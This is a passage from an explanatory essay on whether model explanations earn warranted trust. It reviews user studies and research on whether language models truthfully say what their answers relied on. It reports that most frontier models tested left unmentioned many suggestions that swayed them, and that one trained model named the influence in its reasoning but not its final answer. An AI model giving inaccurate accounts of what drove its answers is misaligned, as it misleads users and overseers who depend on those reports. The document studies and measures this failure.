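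The two results are compatible. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether people trusted a classifier with an obvious fault, which the explanations exposed. Bansal and colleagues measured whether people accepted individual pieces of advice, and wrong advice can come with a reasonable explanation.

The most informative study with language models is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so they could control whether each answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

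Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Three of the 12 explanations of incorrect answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on incorrect answers with no explanation, though this finding rests on very few examples.

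The explanations in Kim and colleagues' study were free-text rationales that argued for the answer without describing how the model had reached it. A rationale that selects part of the context may work more like a source when the context contains retrieved documents, because it directs the reader to a passage they can check. If the user wrote the whole context, it only directs them back to their own words. This comparison is a guess, because the study did not test rationales of this kind.

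*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could not check the answer. Written reasoning and explanations produced after the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Only a "dual explanation", which presumably presents both sides, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A developer could try something similar with rationales. Besides finding the smallest subset of the input that leads the model to predict "pneumonia", they could search for a small subset that leads it to predict the runner-up, say "bronchitis". Such a subset might not exist, but if it does, the doctor would see the best evidence for each diagnosis. The second subset might also include a line that the first left out because it counted against pneumonia.

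### Acceptance and warranted trust

These studies share a useful standard. An explanation supports warranted trust if it makes people accept right predictions more often than wrong ones, by a wider margin than before. If acceptance rises equally for both, the explanation has only been persuasive. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and people respond to its predictions in these invented ways:

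| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Share of accepted predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Persuasive | 85% | 65% | 84% |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 91% |

People accept far more predictions with the persuasive explanation, but the predictions they accept are slightly less likely to be right. They would probably still say in a survey that they liked it, so we can't distinguish it from the informative one using opinions about usefulness, which Khati and colleagues collected for CodeQ.

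None of these studies tested rationales that are sufficient subsets of a language model's context. A fair test would use predictions already known to be right or wrong, including many wrong ones, and show one group of people the real rationales and another group random subsets of the same length. If both groups accepted the same predictions, the rationales would only be making the predictions seem more authoritative.

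### Asking the model what it relied on

Asking the model what its answer depended on is much simpler than searching for a rationale, and the user gets a plain sentence, but that sentence may be false. In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave models factual questions together with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each response with a line stating what the answer depended on.

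To test whether the model's answer depended on the suggestion, the researchers removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. They called the suggestion influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but repeated it at most once in the four new samples. They called it non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if at least three of the new answers matched the suggestion. They did not score the remaining cases.

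A model can therefore make two kinds of error. An omission is a failure to mention an influential suggestion, and a false attribution is a claim to have relied on a non-influential one. Balanced accuracy combines them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2}.$$

A model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.5, as does one that never does.

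Nine of the eleven frontier models tested acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was only about 0.53. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of the influential suggestions and credited 23% of those that had made no difference, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66, the highest in the group.

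Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to do better, with a method they call CREDIT. They took each model's own responses and replaced only the last line, so that it named the suggestion if removing it changed the answer and "none" if it didn't. Then they fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses. These are the results on new questions:

| Model | Omissions, before and after | False attributions, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
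|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100%, 14% | 1%, 14% | 0.49, 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 6% | 21%, 14% | 0.80, 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66%, 7% | 14%, 20% | 0.60, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56%, 19% | 19%, 12% | 0.62, 0.85 |

Part of this improvement is easy to get. Models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own, so crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it already scores fairly well. When the answer does match, it is harder to tell whether the model would have given it without the suggestion. In these cases, balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model learned more than to check for a match.

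After being trained to mention the suggestion in its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B reached 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answer, which may be all the user reads.

The skill also transfers unevenly to kinds of information the models were not trained on. CREDIT trained them on user suggestions, retrieved passages, software tool outputs and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B also improved on some other kinds, such as data attached to the question, but it barely improved on notes in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

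In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict the effect of removing part of the input. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% with the same kind of training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has better access to its own workings than another model does. The original model stays unchanged, so anyone can check the copy's predictions against it. But the experiment used one simple kind of hint in a fixed place, which is very different from identifying which words in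 a long document mattered.

### When a statement can replace a search

A model's statement such as "I would not have given this answer without your suggestion" means that the suggestion was necessary, while a rationale consists of tokens that are sufficient for the prediction. An accurate statement can therefore replace a test that removes the suggestion, but it can't replace a search for a rationale unless the model has learned to name a sufficient subset of tokens.

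Even an accurate "none" can mislead. Suppose two retrieved passages give the same answer, which the model would not have known without them. Removing just one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither passage is influential under Zhou and colleagues' definition and "none" is correct, although the answer came entirely from the passages. Their tests avoid this situation because they use either a single piece of information or pieces that conflict.

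Many users want to know whether a particular input was necessary for the prediction. For example, someone who suggests an answer and hears the model agree wants to know whether it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. The model's own statement about this is good enough if the model has trained on the kind of information in question, its error rate for that kind is known, and a mistake would do little harm. The statement takes no extra runs, whereas testing ten documents by removing each one in turn and sampling four answers each time takes 40. An organisation could check a random sample of statements with removal tests and use the error rate to decide how far to rely on the rest.

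Both papers advise against relying on the statement alone when a mistake would be serious. Even after training, Qwen3-8B was wrong in about one in six cases across several kinds of information. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may read "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge, and recommend running the model again without each piece of information. Li and colleagues call for more rigorous methods to confirm such statements.

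A developer can check a rationale by running the model on the selected tokens alone, no matter how those tokens were found, so the developer could start by asking the model which words were enough for its prediction. If the model makes the same prediction from only those words and the last token, they form a sufficient subset, even if the model's account of its own reasoning is otherwise worthless. The developer can then remove any tokens the prediction doesn't need, and has to run a full search only if the check fails.
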